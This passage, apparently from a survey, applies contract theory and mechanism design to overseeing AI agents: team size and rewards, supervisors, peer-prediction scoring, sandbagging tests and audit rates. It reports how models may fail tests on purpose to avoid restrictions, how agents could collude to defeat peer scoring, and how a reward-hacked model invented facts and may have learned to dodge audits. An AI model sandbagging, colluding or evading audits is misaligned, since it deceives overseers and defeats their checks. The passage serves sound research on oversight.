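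His remedy, CREDIT, replays each game with and without the check, in several versions that look identical but have different unsafe options. It rewards a check only if the check improved the result in every version. Under CREDIT, Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8 kept checking after the pattern changed. The method suits a developer with a simulator, but not a regulator or a marketplace, which cannot replay what live agents did.

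### Choosing the size of the team

A principal can also change how many agents share the work. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, works out the best team size and the best reward together. The model has *n* identical agents. Effort *e* costs an agent ce²/2, and each unit of output sells for a price *q*. The principal sees only a noisy measure of total effort:

y = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + ε

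The error ε has mean zero and variance G(n)σ², where σ² represents how hard performance is to measure. Ray assumes that G(n) grows faster than the team, because large teams are harder to assess.

The principal pays each agent a fixed amount plus *b* times *y*. An extra unit of effort earns an agent *b* whatever the others do, so each agent chooses e = b/c. Ray also assumes that agents dislike uncertain pay. An agent values its pay at the average minus r/2 times the variance, where *r* measures its aversion to risk. A larger *b* brings more effort but exposes every agent to more measurement error, and the principal has to raise the fixed payment to make up for it. The best compromise is

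b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²)

and the principal's profit is then nqb/(2c). Adding agents raises *n* but lowers *b*, because it adds noise. Profit is highest where

nG′(n) − G(n) = 1/(rcσ²)

The left side increases with *n*. The best team is therefore smaller when performance is harder to measure, effort costs more or agents are more averse to risk.

Ray's main result is that when G(n) is a power function, Anᵞ with γ greater than 1, the best reward is b = q(γ − 1)/γ, which does not depend on *r*, *c* or σ². When the environment changes, the principal should therefore change the size of the team and keep the reward the same. For example, if G(n) = n², q = c = 1 and r = 0.01, the best reward stays at 1/2 when σ² rises from 1 to 4.

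| Situation | Agents | Reward *b* | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| More noise, same team | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| More noise, best team | 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Halving the team returns the variance G(n)σ² to 100, so the old reward is best again. If G(n) is not a power function, the best reward changes, but less than it would with a fixed team. The best reward always depends on the price *q*.

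The advice would be convenient for a firm, because it can change the number of agents in a setting, while changing their rewards may require retraining. But the advice depends on strong assumptions. Ray acknowledges that the exact result probably fails if the agents differ, and that the model leaves out every motive except money. Yildirim (2023), in *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams*, found that it may be best to reward even identical agents unequally when one agent's effort can replace another's. One agent then becomes a leader that overworks while the rest do less.

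The assumptions about noise and risk matter even more. If each agent added its own independent error, the variance would grow only in proportion to team size, and profit would keep rising as agents were added. Without risk aversion, noise would not matter and the optimal team size would again have no limit. Ray suggests that an AI agent might avoid risk because a low payoff could use up its budget and shut it down, or that *r* could stand for a preference for safety. That may be true of some systems, but Ray plots the formulas and does not test them on language models. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) supports the general direction of the result, finding that small human teams can have more efficient contracts when the employer sees only joint output.

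### Paying a supervisor

Ray then adds a supervisor, possibly another AI agent, that can make the measure more accurate. If the supervisor spends *m* on monitoring, the variance falls to G(n)σ²/m, and the monitoring costs it km. The principal cannot see *m*, so it pays the supervisor a fixed amount plus β times *y*. Monitoring makes the supervisor's pay steadier but does not raise its average, so a supervisor indifferent to risk would not monitor at all.

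The best reward for the supervisor is β = b√(n/2). The best reward for the workers is still q(γ − 1)/γ when G(n) is a power function. Supervision covers its cost by making larger teams possible. In the example above, with σ² = 1 and k = 0.25, the best team grows from 10 workers to 25 and profit rises from 2.5 to 3.125. The supervisor is worth paying only if the supervised team is more than twice as large as the unsupervised one.

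In this model, the principal invests less in supervision when performance becomes harder to measure. If σ² rises to 4, the best supervised team shrinks to about 6 workers and the supervisor's reward halves. Profit is then 0.78, less than the 1.25 the principal could earn with 5 workers and no supervisor.

Ray also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers. Suppose a firm has two teams to staff. One supervisor has half the monitoring cost of the other (k = 0.125 instead of 0.25), and one group of workers has half the effort cost of the other (c = 0.5 instead of 1). With the other numbers as before and σ² = 1, the firm earns 50 + 3.125 if the better supervisor oversees the better workers, but only 25 + 6.25 if the better supervisor oversees the weaker workers. This is because good workers make a larger team worthwhile, and accurate monitoring is worth more in a larger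 team. The reasoning covers only profit, and a firm worried about accidents might want its best supervisor wherever the workers are least reliable.

### When the agent's options are unknown

In Ray's model, the principal knows what the agents can do and what it costs them, but a principal working with AI agents may know neither. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) studies a principal that knows some of an agent's possible actions but suspects there are others. The principal judges each contract by the worst result that any unknown action could bring.

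A linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output, guarantees the principal a minimum payoff in this situation. Suppose the agent gets one third of output, and the principal knows of an action that would earn the agent 400 after costs. The agent will choose a different action only if it earns at least 400 after costs. The agent's pay is therefore at least 400, and the principal receives twice that pay, so it gets at least 800.

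Carroll proves that no other form of contract gives a better guarantee than a linear one. If the known action produces *E* on average at a cost of *c*, the best share to give the agent is √(*c*/*E*), and the principal is sure of at least (√*E* − √*c*)². With *E* = 100 and *c* = 25, the best share is one half and the guarantee is 25. The known action would earn the agent the same 25 after costs if the contract instead paid a bonus of 50 for any output of 60 or more. But the agent might then find a costless trick that produces 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. It would prefer the trick, which would leave the principal with about 5. Under the linear contract, the agent would prefer a costless trick only if it produced more than 50 on average, which would leave the principal with more than 25.

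Later work supports and extends the result. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* shows that a principal can sometimes gain a great deal by choosing at random among several linear contracts, but not by using nonlinear ones. Dai and Toikka (2022), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, found that contracts robust in Carroll's sense align team members' interests, and that profit-sharing is best if the team must divide exactly what it produces. Free-riding remains, however, and the principal gets a guarantee only if the actions it knows about are productive enough.

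The guarantee depends on how bad the worst possible output is. Carroll sets the worst output at zero, which in the example means that the agent can waste the principal's money but cannot destroy anything. If the worst output is −L, the best linear contract pays a share of the amount by which output exceeds −L, and the guarantee becomes

E + c − 2√(c(E + L))

In the same example, the guarantee falls to zero when *L* is about 56 and to −75 when *L* is 300. The contract would then pay the agent all 100 that the known action produces, so the principal would do better not to delegate. The UK AI Security Institute lists this as an open problem, because overseers of AI agents do not want to rule out the possibility of actions comparable to corporate sabotage. Carroll adds that the model is unsuitable if an agent could gain a lot from a harmful action, such as stealing all the output.

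Sharing output is therefore a sensible way to reward an agent whose worst mistakes are tolerable, but it cannot replace permissions that block catastrophic actions. Those permissions have to cover actions that nobody has thought of. The linear contract was attractive because its designer does not know everything the agent could do, and the permissions have to work despite the same lack of knowledge.

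### Choosing the team by algorithm

The principal may also have to decide which agents to reward. In the standard model, each agent either works or does not, and the project either succeeds or fails. Success is worth 1 to the principal, and its probability is *f*(*S*) when the agents in the set *S* work. An agent's marginal contribution is the amount by which this probability falls if that agent stops working. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026) explain in *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* that an agent will work only if its share of the reward is at least its cost of working divided by its marginal contribution.

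Suppose one agent succeeds with probability 0.6 and two agents with probability 0.8, and that work costs each agent 0.05. A single agent needs a share of 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083, which leaves the principal with 0.55. In a team of two, each agent adds only 0.2 to the probability of success and needs a share of 0.25, so the principal keeps half of 0.8, or 0.40. The second agent adds more to the project than its work costs, but the principal is better off without it.

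With 30 agents there are more than a billion possible teams, so the principal cannot compare them all. The way the agents' efforts combine determines how close an efficient algorithm can get to the best contract. If each agent adds a fixed amount to the chance of success, the algorithm can get as close as the principal likes. If the agents are substitutes, so that each adds less as the team grows, the algorithm can guarantee only a fraction of the best profit. An algorithm from 2023 guaranteed about 0.2%. Feldman and colleagues raised this to 16% in September 2026, and *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised it to 43% two months later. These guarantees cover the hardest cases, and typical results may be much better.

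Feldman and colleagues also show that the best contract is hard to approximate for some teams. When each agent suits some tasks better than others, removing one agent can set off a chain of reassignments, so the share an agent needs depends on the whole team. No efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best contract for such teams unless P equals NP, which would contradict a famous conjecture in computer science. For one broad class of teams whose members can also complement one another, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any useful fraction of what the best contract achieves. This matters for AI teams, since a programmer and a tester each achieve little without the other.

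Whether agents are substitutes or complements also affects how much the principal should tell them. An agent will want a larger share if it learns that its work will make little difference to a particular project, so a principal can sometimes save money by withholding that information. Dütting and colleagues prove that a principal who tells substitutes everything still gets at least three quarters of the best possible profit, because it can drop the agents that have become expensive. With complements, dropping one agent can ruin the project, and a principal that tells them everything can lose its entire profit. However, the model leaves out ethical constraints, and the AI teams that Shen and colleagues studied lost such constraints partly because agents knew too little about the whole task.

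### Learning contracts from experience

These algorithms require each agent's cost and the chance of success for any team they consider. A principal that lacks this information can try different contracts and learn from the results. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a learning principal offered contracts to a single trained agent working on mathematics problems, in a setting with a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3.2. The principal tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds and settled on one close to the theoretical best. However, the agent had stopped learning, so its response to each share stayed the same.

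Learning a contract for several agents is harder when the agents are still learning, because the principal's knowledge of how they respond goes out of date. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) has the principal and the agents learn together by reinforcement learning. The principal adjusts the share it offers, while the agents adjust their behaviour and can turn down a contract that would lose them money. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) develops a theory for the same situation in large, uncertain environments.

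*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) describes a program that improves a contract step by step. At each step, a solver computes the equilibrium that the agents would reach under the current contract and how a small change in the contract would shift it. The program uses these results to adjust the contract. The paper mentions no earlier algorithm for several agents that could be run in practice, which suggests that this work is new. The method relies on agents reaching the computed equilibrium, and Malenfant's experiments show that some language models do not follow their payoffs that closely.

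A principal can allow for imperfect responses by paying more. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies a single agent that may choose any action whose payoff is within a small amount δ of its best. It looks for the contract that gives the principal the most when the agent picks whichever of these actions is worst for the principal. This precaution reduces profit more in a team. In the example with success probabilities of 0.6 with one agent and 0.8 with two, the minimum share leaves an agent indifferent between working and not working. To guard against a δ of 0.01, the principal must raise a single agent's share from 0.083 to 0.1, which lowers profit from 0.55 to 0.54. With two agents, each share must rise from 0.25 to 0.3, which lowers profit from 0.40 to 0.32.

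The agent and the principal may also disagree about what the agent's actions will achieve. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies this problem for an agent that makes a series of decisions, where the principal has to infer the agent's beliefs to design a suitable contract. Suppose the single agent in the example thinks its work succeeds with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6. A share of 0.083 is then worth only 0.033 to it, less than the work's cost of 0.05. The principal has to offer a share of at least 0.125 or convince the agent that its work is more likely to succeed.

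## Scoring agents against one another

A contract depends on a result the principal can observe, and sometimes there is none. A firm that asks several agents whether a program is secure may not learn which were right until someone breaks in. But if the agents have related information, the firm can reward each one according to how well its report fits the others.

### What an agent can hide

In Bergemann and colleagues' framework, an agent's type is everything the principal does not know about it: its aims, the actions it can take, and its information about the world. In a group, the type also includes the agent's beliefs about the other agents' types.

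The agent first makes a report. The principal, following rules it fixed in advance, responds with a recommended course of action and a schedule of rewards, and the agent then acts. The report need not be a statement; Bergemann and colleagues also count test scores, requests for approval, conduct on probation and behaviour during training. An agent that fails a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, in effect reports that it is less capable than it is. It may do this without any plan, because training that removes the misconduct overseers detect will leave the misconduct they miss.

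An agent can pretend to be weaker than it is, but not stronger. The principal also has to deter double deviations, in which an agent misreports its strength and then disobeys. For example, an agent might pretend to be weak to get light supervision, then do something a weak agent could not do.

A theorem called the revelation principle narrows the search among the endless possible schemes of tests, rewards and permissions. If a scheme produces some outcome in equilibrium, then a scheme in which agents report their types honestly and follow the recommendations can produce it too. Suppose an agent able to solve 90 test problems solves only 50, because agents that solve 50 get access to customer data. If the principal gave the same access to agents that solve 90, the agent would have no reason to fail problems on purpose. The outcome would be the same, so the principal loses nothing by considering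 only honest schemes.

The principle does not imply that agents are honest under the rules a principal actually uses. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that it also does not guarantee that the honest scheme is simple, fast or computable. Bergemann and colleagues show that a computer can quickly check whether a given policy is achievable when the possibilities are finite, but finding the best policy is harder.

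### When tests can screen out bias

Bergemann and colleagues apply the framework to sandbagging with a simple model. The right action, such as an amount to spend, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The agent observes the right amount but wants to exceed it by its bias, *b*. The principal tests the agent's ability, the highest amount it can spend, and then sets a cap. A low cap limits overspending but also blocks large amounts when they are right. If the principal knew the bias, the best cap would be 1 − *b*, or the agent's ability if that is lower.

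Suppose half the agents can spend up to 0.8 and the other half, the abler ones, up to 1.

| Case | Bias of weaker and abler agents | Ideal caps | Best achievable caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agents are less biased | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.9 |
| Abler agents are more biased | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.71 for both |

When more capable agents are less biased, a more capable agent that pretended to be weak would only get a lower cap. Weaker agents would like the higher cap but cannot pass the test for it. So the principal does as well as if it knew every agent's type.

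If more capable agents are more biased, they will fail the test on purpose to get the cap of 0.8. The principal then does best by giving everyone the same cap of about 0.71, which requires no test. Bergemann and colleagues prove that both results hold generally in their model. If bias first rises with capability and then falls, the best policy gives moderately capable agents a common cap and relaxes it for those that turn out to be highly capable.

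This is awkward for AI companies, because their safety policies place stricter conditions on models that score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities. If those conditions limit what a model can do, a model that seeks more freedom has a reason to underperform. Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. The principal would also need to know how bias varies with ability, which is hard to establish if models may be hiding both.

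A related result concerns the value of understanding an agent's bias when all agents are equally able. If the principal knows only the mean and variance of the bias, and no possible bias is too large, the best cap is

1 − √(mean² + variance)

With this cap, uncertainty about an agent's bias can even help the principal. The average squared error is about 0.075 if the bias is certain to be 0.4, but about 0.070 if it is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.55, because the cap limits the damage from a high bias and the principal gains if the bias is low. When the mean bias is 0.1, uncertainty increases the error from 0.009 if the bias is certain to 0.015 if it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. Better knowledge of an agent's aims is therefore worth more when the agent is already close to aligned.

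### Scoring one report against another

With two or more agents, the principal can use what each agent's type implies about the others. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate this with two agents and two equally likely states, which could be that a program is safe or unsafe to release. If it is safe, both agents see a high signal, H. If it is unsafe, one agent, chosen at random with equal probability, sees a low signal, L, and the other sees H. The principal gets 1 if both agents approve a safe program or both reject an unsafe one, and 0 otherwise. Each agent prefers to approve the program whether or not it is safe.

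An agent's type here is its signal. An agent that sees L knows that the other saw H. An agent that sees H thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other also saw H, because both agents see H half the time and it alone sees H a quarter of the time.

The principal treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report. Reporting H counts as forecasting H with probability 2/3, and reporting L counts as forecasting H with certainty. The score is twice the forecast probability of the other agent's actual report, minus the sum of the squared forecast probabilities. An agent's expected score is highest when the forecast matches its true belief.

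| Own report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the other agent is honest. An agent that saw H expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 if it tells the truth and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 if it reports L. An agent that saw L gets 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for reporting H, so either type loses 2/9 by lying.

The principal then tells both agents to approve if both reported H and to reject otherwise. It blocks any other action and subtracts from each agent's reward whatever that agent gains by approving. The agents now care only about their scores, so honesty is an equilibrium and the principal always gets its full payoff of 1.

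The method can enforce any rule of conduct the agents can follow, provided different types hold different beliefs about the other agents. If an agent that saw H and an agent that saw L expected the same reports from others, they would make identical forecasts and the score could not distinguish them.

The score must also outweigh whatever else an agent could gain by lying. If that gain is at most *M*, multiplying the score by *M*/δ is enough, where δ is the smallest squared distance between any two types' beliefs. In the example, δ is 2/9, so a possible gain of 10 calls for a multiplier of 45. If one type gave H a probability of 50% and the other 51%, δ would be 0.0002 and the multiplier 50,000.

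### How the agents can defeat the scheme

Honesty is not the only equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 always reports L and agent 2 always reports H. Agent 1 scores 1 and would score only 7/9 by switching to H. Agent 2 scores 1/9 and would score −1 by switching to L. Neither gains by switching, but their reports carry no information. Both agents reject every program, which is right half the time, so the principal gets ½ instead of 1. Scaling up the rewards would not help, because every score would grow in proportion. Agent 1 prefers this outcome, since it would average only 2/3 if both agents were honest.

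The agents could also agree to report H every time. Each would then score 7/9, more than the 2/3 they average by being honest, and the principal would again get ½. This is not an equilibrium, because either agent could score 1 by switching to L, so the agents would need some way to enforce the agreement. But a developer could accidentally produce the same behaviour by training both agents on their combined score, since two reports of H have the highest total in the table. A shared reward can prevent free-riding in a team, but here it would make the reports uninformative.

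A principal that uses the scheme repeatedly has some protection, because long runs of the same pair of reports are suspicious. An honest pair would report L and H, in the same order, ten times in a row about once in a million attempts, and would both report H ten times in a row about once in a thousand. The agents could avoid suspicion by varying their reports at the expected frequencies, regardless of what they saw, but they would then earn no more than by reporting honestly.

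Bergemann and colleagues require only that honesty be one of the equilibria. They leave to future work the design of schemes that rule out bad equilibria and deter collusion.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Bergemann and colleagues present peer scoring as a benchmark in the spirit of Crémer and McLean (1988). *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* describes a similar scheme for bidders whose valuations are correlated, in which the seller attaches to each bidder's offer a side bet on the other bids. If the bets are well chosen, honest bidders break even on average and liars lose, so the seller can keep the whole gain from the sale. Sellers do not do this in practice. The bets may need to be enormous, bidders may refuse to risk such losses, and the seller has to know exactly what each type of bidder believes about the others.

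The case for applying the idea to AI agents is that one of these obstacles may disappear, because training rewards are free and a developer can multiply them by 50,000 if necessary. This argument works for developers but not for a marketplace or a regulator. A marketplace can take no more from a visiting agent's owner than its deposit and future business, so the scheme would fail there whenever types have similar beliefs.

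The requirement that the principal know the agents' beliefs is harder to defend. In the example, the principal assumes that an agent that saw H thinks the other agent is 2/3 likely to have seen H too. If the agent instead puts that probability above 5/6, it will report L. This margin for error is fairly wide, but it shrinks as the types' beliefs get closer together. Bergemann and colleagues accept that current AI agents may not have sophisticated beliefs about one another. They argue that future agents might, and that researchers will understand simpler and sturdier schemes better by comparing them with this ideal case.

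The general scheme also has a requirement that the example does not show. The principal has to cancel the agent's own payoff from each action. If that payoff depends on the state of the world, the principal would need to observe the state when it pays the reward, even though peer scoring was meant to work without knowing the truth.

The benchmark therefore shows that correlated knowledge can replace direct checking in principle, but not how well the method would work when beliefs are estimated from data, penalties are limited and agents can communicate.

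### Coupled rewards

A principal can also make one agent's reward depend on another agent's actions. Bergemann and colleagues study two agents that both observe the right action, θ, but have biases b₁ and b₂. Left alone, agent 1 chooses θ + b₁ and agent 2 chooses θ + b₂. The principal knows neither bias, but it knows a rule that links them, so it could calculate either one from the other. The biases must point in opposite directions, and the larger one is, the larger the other must be.

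The simplest such rule is that the biases are equal and opposite. The rewards then reduce to a penalty for disagreement. Suppose b₁ = 0.2 and b₂ = −0.2, and each agent loses 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions. Agent 1 would like to go higher, but its penalty grows as it moves away from agent 2. In the only equilibrium, agent 1 chooses θ + 0.02 and agent 2 chooses θ − 0.02, which cuts the principal's total squared error from 0.08 to 0.0008. The principal can bring both actions as close to θ as it likes by increasing the penalty.

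The penalty pulls the agents towards each other, and they end up near the right action only because their biases cancel. If both had a bias of 0.2, they would agree on θ + 0.2 and incur no penalty. If the biases were 0.2 and −0.1, a larger penalty would bring the agents together at θ + 0.05, which is still 0.05 above the right action.

When another known rule relates the two agents' biases, Bergemann and colleagues adjust the two rewards separately. For example, if agent 2's bias is always twice as large as agent 1's and in the opposite direction, agent 2 needs roughly twice the penalty. In equilibrium, the size of the disagreement reveals both biases, and the rewards correct for them. The agents act at the same time, so the principal does not have to ask about the biases first.

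It is hard to imagine a principal outside a laboratory knowing exactly how two hidden biases are related without knowing either bias. A developer might come close by training two agents to lean in opposite directions. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not follow any such rule, and they leave open how best to couple the agents' rewards when they do not.

The economics newsletter Knowledge Problem objects that a designer has to build the coupling by hand and that the model is static, with the designer's beliefs fixed. It prefers markets, in which prices link participants' incentives automatically. In one year-long trial, an electricity auction for more than a hundred households cut peak demand by 15 to 17 percent. Each household's device responded to a price that changed with everyone's demand. Pricing works well for a scarce resource such as electricity, but there is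 no obvious price that would reveal which of the agents' answers to a question are true.

### Peer prediction with language models

A practical scheme has to find out how agents' answers are related without assuming that the principal knows. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give this job to another language model, which they call the expert. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. The expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read, called the source, gets the score

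log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The source scores log 2, or about 0.69, if its answer raises the probability from 10% to 20%, and −0.69 if its answer lowers the probability to 5%. The program repeats this for every pair and adds up the scores. Before each prediction, the expert receives three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how the answers tend to correlate.

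The method relies on better-informed agents being able to predict less-informed ones, but not the reverse. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this in their slides with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people think the answer is 3, but it is 4, and even the people who set the question for a 1982 American college entrance test got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, while someone who believes it is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. A person who cannot solve the puzzle could use these predictions to find the better solver.

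Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, and that no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher score. This makes the uninformative equilibrium in the two-agent example less attractive, because a participant that always gave the same answer would tell the expert nothing and score zero. But participants could score as well with a consistent code as with honesty. For example, the scores would not change if every participant swapped true and false and the expert learned to expect it.

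They call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic. A second theorem instead assumes a large and varied pool of participants and experts whose beliefs come from the same population and do not differ too much, and it shows that honesty is then approximately an equilibrium.

For their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer scores to those with low ones. The expert model had 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth as many as the participants. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. The peer-score training never used the correct answers, but it recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on ratings from a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

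Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. A judge that rated answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer scoring worked even when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and generally improved as the size gap grew. They explain that a weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer lowers the score more, whereas a strong expert can often work out an answer alone and learns little from the source.

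The detailed results varied with model size and subject. With a 360-million-parameter expert and participants of 3 billion parameters, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and participants of 7 billion, it did so on only 44%, worse than chance. Peer scores correlated strongly with correctness in mathematics and biology (about 0.8), but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). A principal should therefore test an expert on questions with known answers before relying on it elsewhere, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

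Most of the deceptive models had been instructed to deceive. Qiu and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, a model that had learned from ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people, and found the same trend. The participants in the deception tests had at most 27 billion parameters and were not trying to exploit the scoring, so the results do not show how a current frontier model would behave if it understood the scoring rule and had a reason to defeat it.

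### Shared mistakes and lone discoveries

In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests of peer prediction with four participants, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better. With a much weaker expert, the scores usually still favoured the honest models, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The deceptive models did not coordinate their answers, so the tests provide little evidence about deliberate collusion, which Qiu and colleagues leave as an open problem.

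Honest agents can also mislead a principal if they make the same mistakes, because one agent's wrong answer then helps to predict another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

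Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy on questions without a convenient way to check answers, even with 25 times the computation. Peer prediction differs from voting because it rewards information about other answers and can favour a minority. But it still depends on differences between the agents, and copies of one model differ little.

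Other researchers have adapted the method. Jiang et al. (2026), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, score the sources behind an AI-written summary by comparing their positions on each claim, then remove the unreliable ones and rewrite the summary. They report that this makes the summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the approach to training several models together without correct answers to learn from.

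Peer scoring is weakest when one agent knows something the others do not. If a security reviewer finds a flaw that the rest have missed, reporting it does not help predict the other reports, so the reviewer earns nothing for it. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and varied, so that an agent can never be sure it is the only one that knows, but they describe this as a heuristic rather than a robust solution. Such a flaw can matter more than everything the agents agree on, and the principal can reward the reviewer for finding it only by checking the flaw directly.

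## Deciding what to audit and how often

An audit is a check that takes resources and reveals whether a report was true or an agent did what it claimed. For example, it can confirm a security flaw that only one reviewer noticed. A principal that can audit only part of its agents' work has to decide which claims to check, how often, and how heavily to punish false ones.

### When an audit deters a breach

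Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more by it than by anything else they could do. For someone indifferent to risk, punishment is a sufficient deterrent if

p × f ≥ g

where *p* is the probability that the principal detects the breach, *f* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from the breach.

Suppose a marketplace hires agents to test software, and an agent's owner saves $200 if the agent skips the tests and reports that they passed. If the marketplace audits 5% of jobs and the penalty is $1,000, the owner expects to pay only $50 in penalties for each job on which the agent cheats. The marketplace can deter cheating by auditing more than 20% of jobs or by raising the penalty above $4,000.

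Raising the penalty looks better than auditing more often. If an audit costs $50, auditing 20% of 1,000 jobs costs $10,000. Auditing 1% costs $500 and deters cheating just as well if the penalty is $20,000. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least when detection is very rare and punishment very severe.

### Limits on raising the penalty

An owner cannot lose more than it has. If the most it can lose is a $1,000 deposit, the marketplace has to audit at least 20% of jobs. A principal can also punish agents that have no money to lose by excluding them. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025), a principal awards a resource in each round and audits some of the winners. If a winner exaggerated its need, the principal bars it from later rounds. The agent then loses whatever it would have gained in those rounds, so exclusion deters little when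 few rounds remain or when the owner can return under a new name.

A principal that can impose only limited penalties can deter more by punishing dangerous acts without waiting for harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, note that the expected harm from such an act is smaller than the harm when it occurs, so a smaller penalty is enough. Suppose skipped tests lead to a $50,000 loss one time in 100. The marketplace would need to charge only $500 per skipped test if it could detect every one, but would have to collect $50,000 if it waited for the loss.

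Auditors also make mistakes. If they miss a share *a* of the breaches they examine and wrongly find a breach in a share *b* of honest jobs, the condition becomes

p × f × (1 − a − b) ≥ g

False positives weaken deterrence because an owner that may pay the penalty anyway has less reason to be honest. With *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%, the marketplace has to audit 29% of jobs at a penalty of $1,000, and honest owners lose about $29 a job on average. If it audited 1% of jobs, the penalty would have to be about $28,600. The average loss to honest owners would be the same, but it would fall entirely on one honest job in 1,000 and could ruin a small firm. Polinsky and Shavell note that false convictions also discourage people from taking part in useful activities.

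Another reason to keep some penalties low is that an agent already facing the maximum penalty for skipping one test has nothing more to lose by forging the entire report. Penalties should therefore generally rise with the harm, but the penalty for a small breach still has to be large enough to deter it.

The owner of an AI agent usually pays the penalty for what the agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that sanctions change people's conduct through their bodies, assets and feelings, and that a sanction after the event has no demonstrated effect on an AI agent's next act. It is also hard to punish an agent directly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that if a court suspends one instance of a model, the user can open another. If the court suspends the whole model, it also penalises instances that did nothing wrong. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026)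 argues that a sanction can deter an AI agent only if it reaches the agent that acted and impedes that agent's goals. This is hard when agents copy themselves, work in swarms and disappear after a task. For a marketplace or a regulator, Becker's condition therefore describes the owner's decision rather than the agent's.

### Frequent and rare audits in training

A developer can penalize the agent directly through training, where a rare severe penalty may not be equivalent to a frequent mild one. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to earn high scores from a reward model that took little compute to run. This reward model did not check facts, and the language model learned to invent details and state them confidently. In an audit, scores from two better reward models replaced the original score, and the language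 model received an additional penalty if the original score had been much too high.

The experimenters varied the audit rate but kept *p* × *f* at 1. They then had judges compare the model's answers from before and after this training.

| Audit rate | Size of fine | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | about 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

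Rare audits with severe fines were barely better than no audits. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to training, where a few answers with enormous fines dominate an update and make the training signal erratic. Most of the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%, and raising it further to 20% added less than one percentage point. The fines also mattered, since a 5% audit rate gave 68.0% when audits only corrected the score.

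The experimenters also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever one low-compute reward model rated it much higher than another did. With these audits, the model won 73.1% of comparisons, but the share of answers checked grew from a planned 5% to 8.2%, so each audit achieved about as much as a random one. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, so the model may have been learning to avoid audits, although the difference from random auditing could be due to chance. All of these results come from one small model, so a developer should test its own audit rate before relying on them.

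A principal can publish its audit rate, but *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that the principal's estimate of misconduct is reliable only if agents cannot tell, before they act, which actions will be audited. Checks made after the fact generally meet this condition.

### Which claims to check

Economists use the term "costly state verification" for problems in which one party has information that others must pay to check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) uses this idea to help explain why simple debt is so common. A lender that is owed a fixed sum needs to inspect the borrower's accounts only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. In general, a principal can save money by auditing only the claims that benefit whoever makes them.

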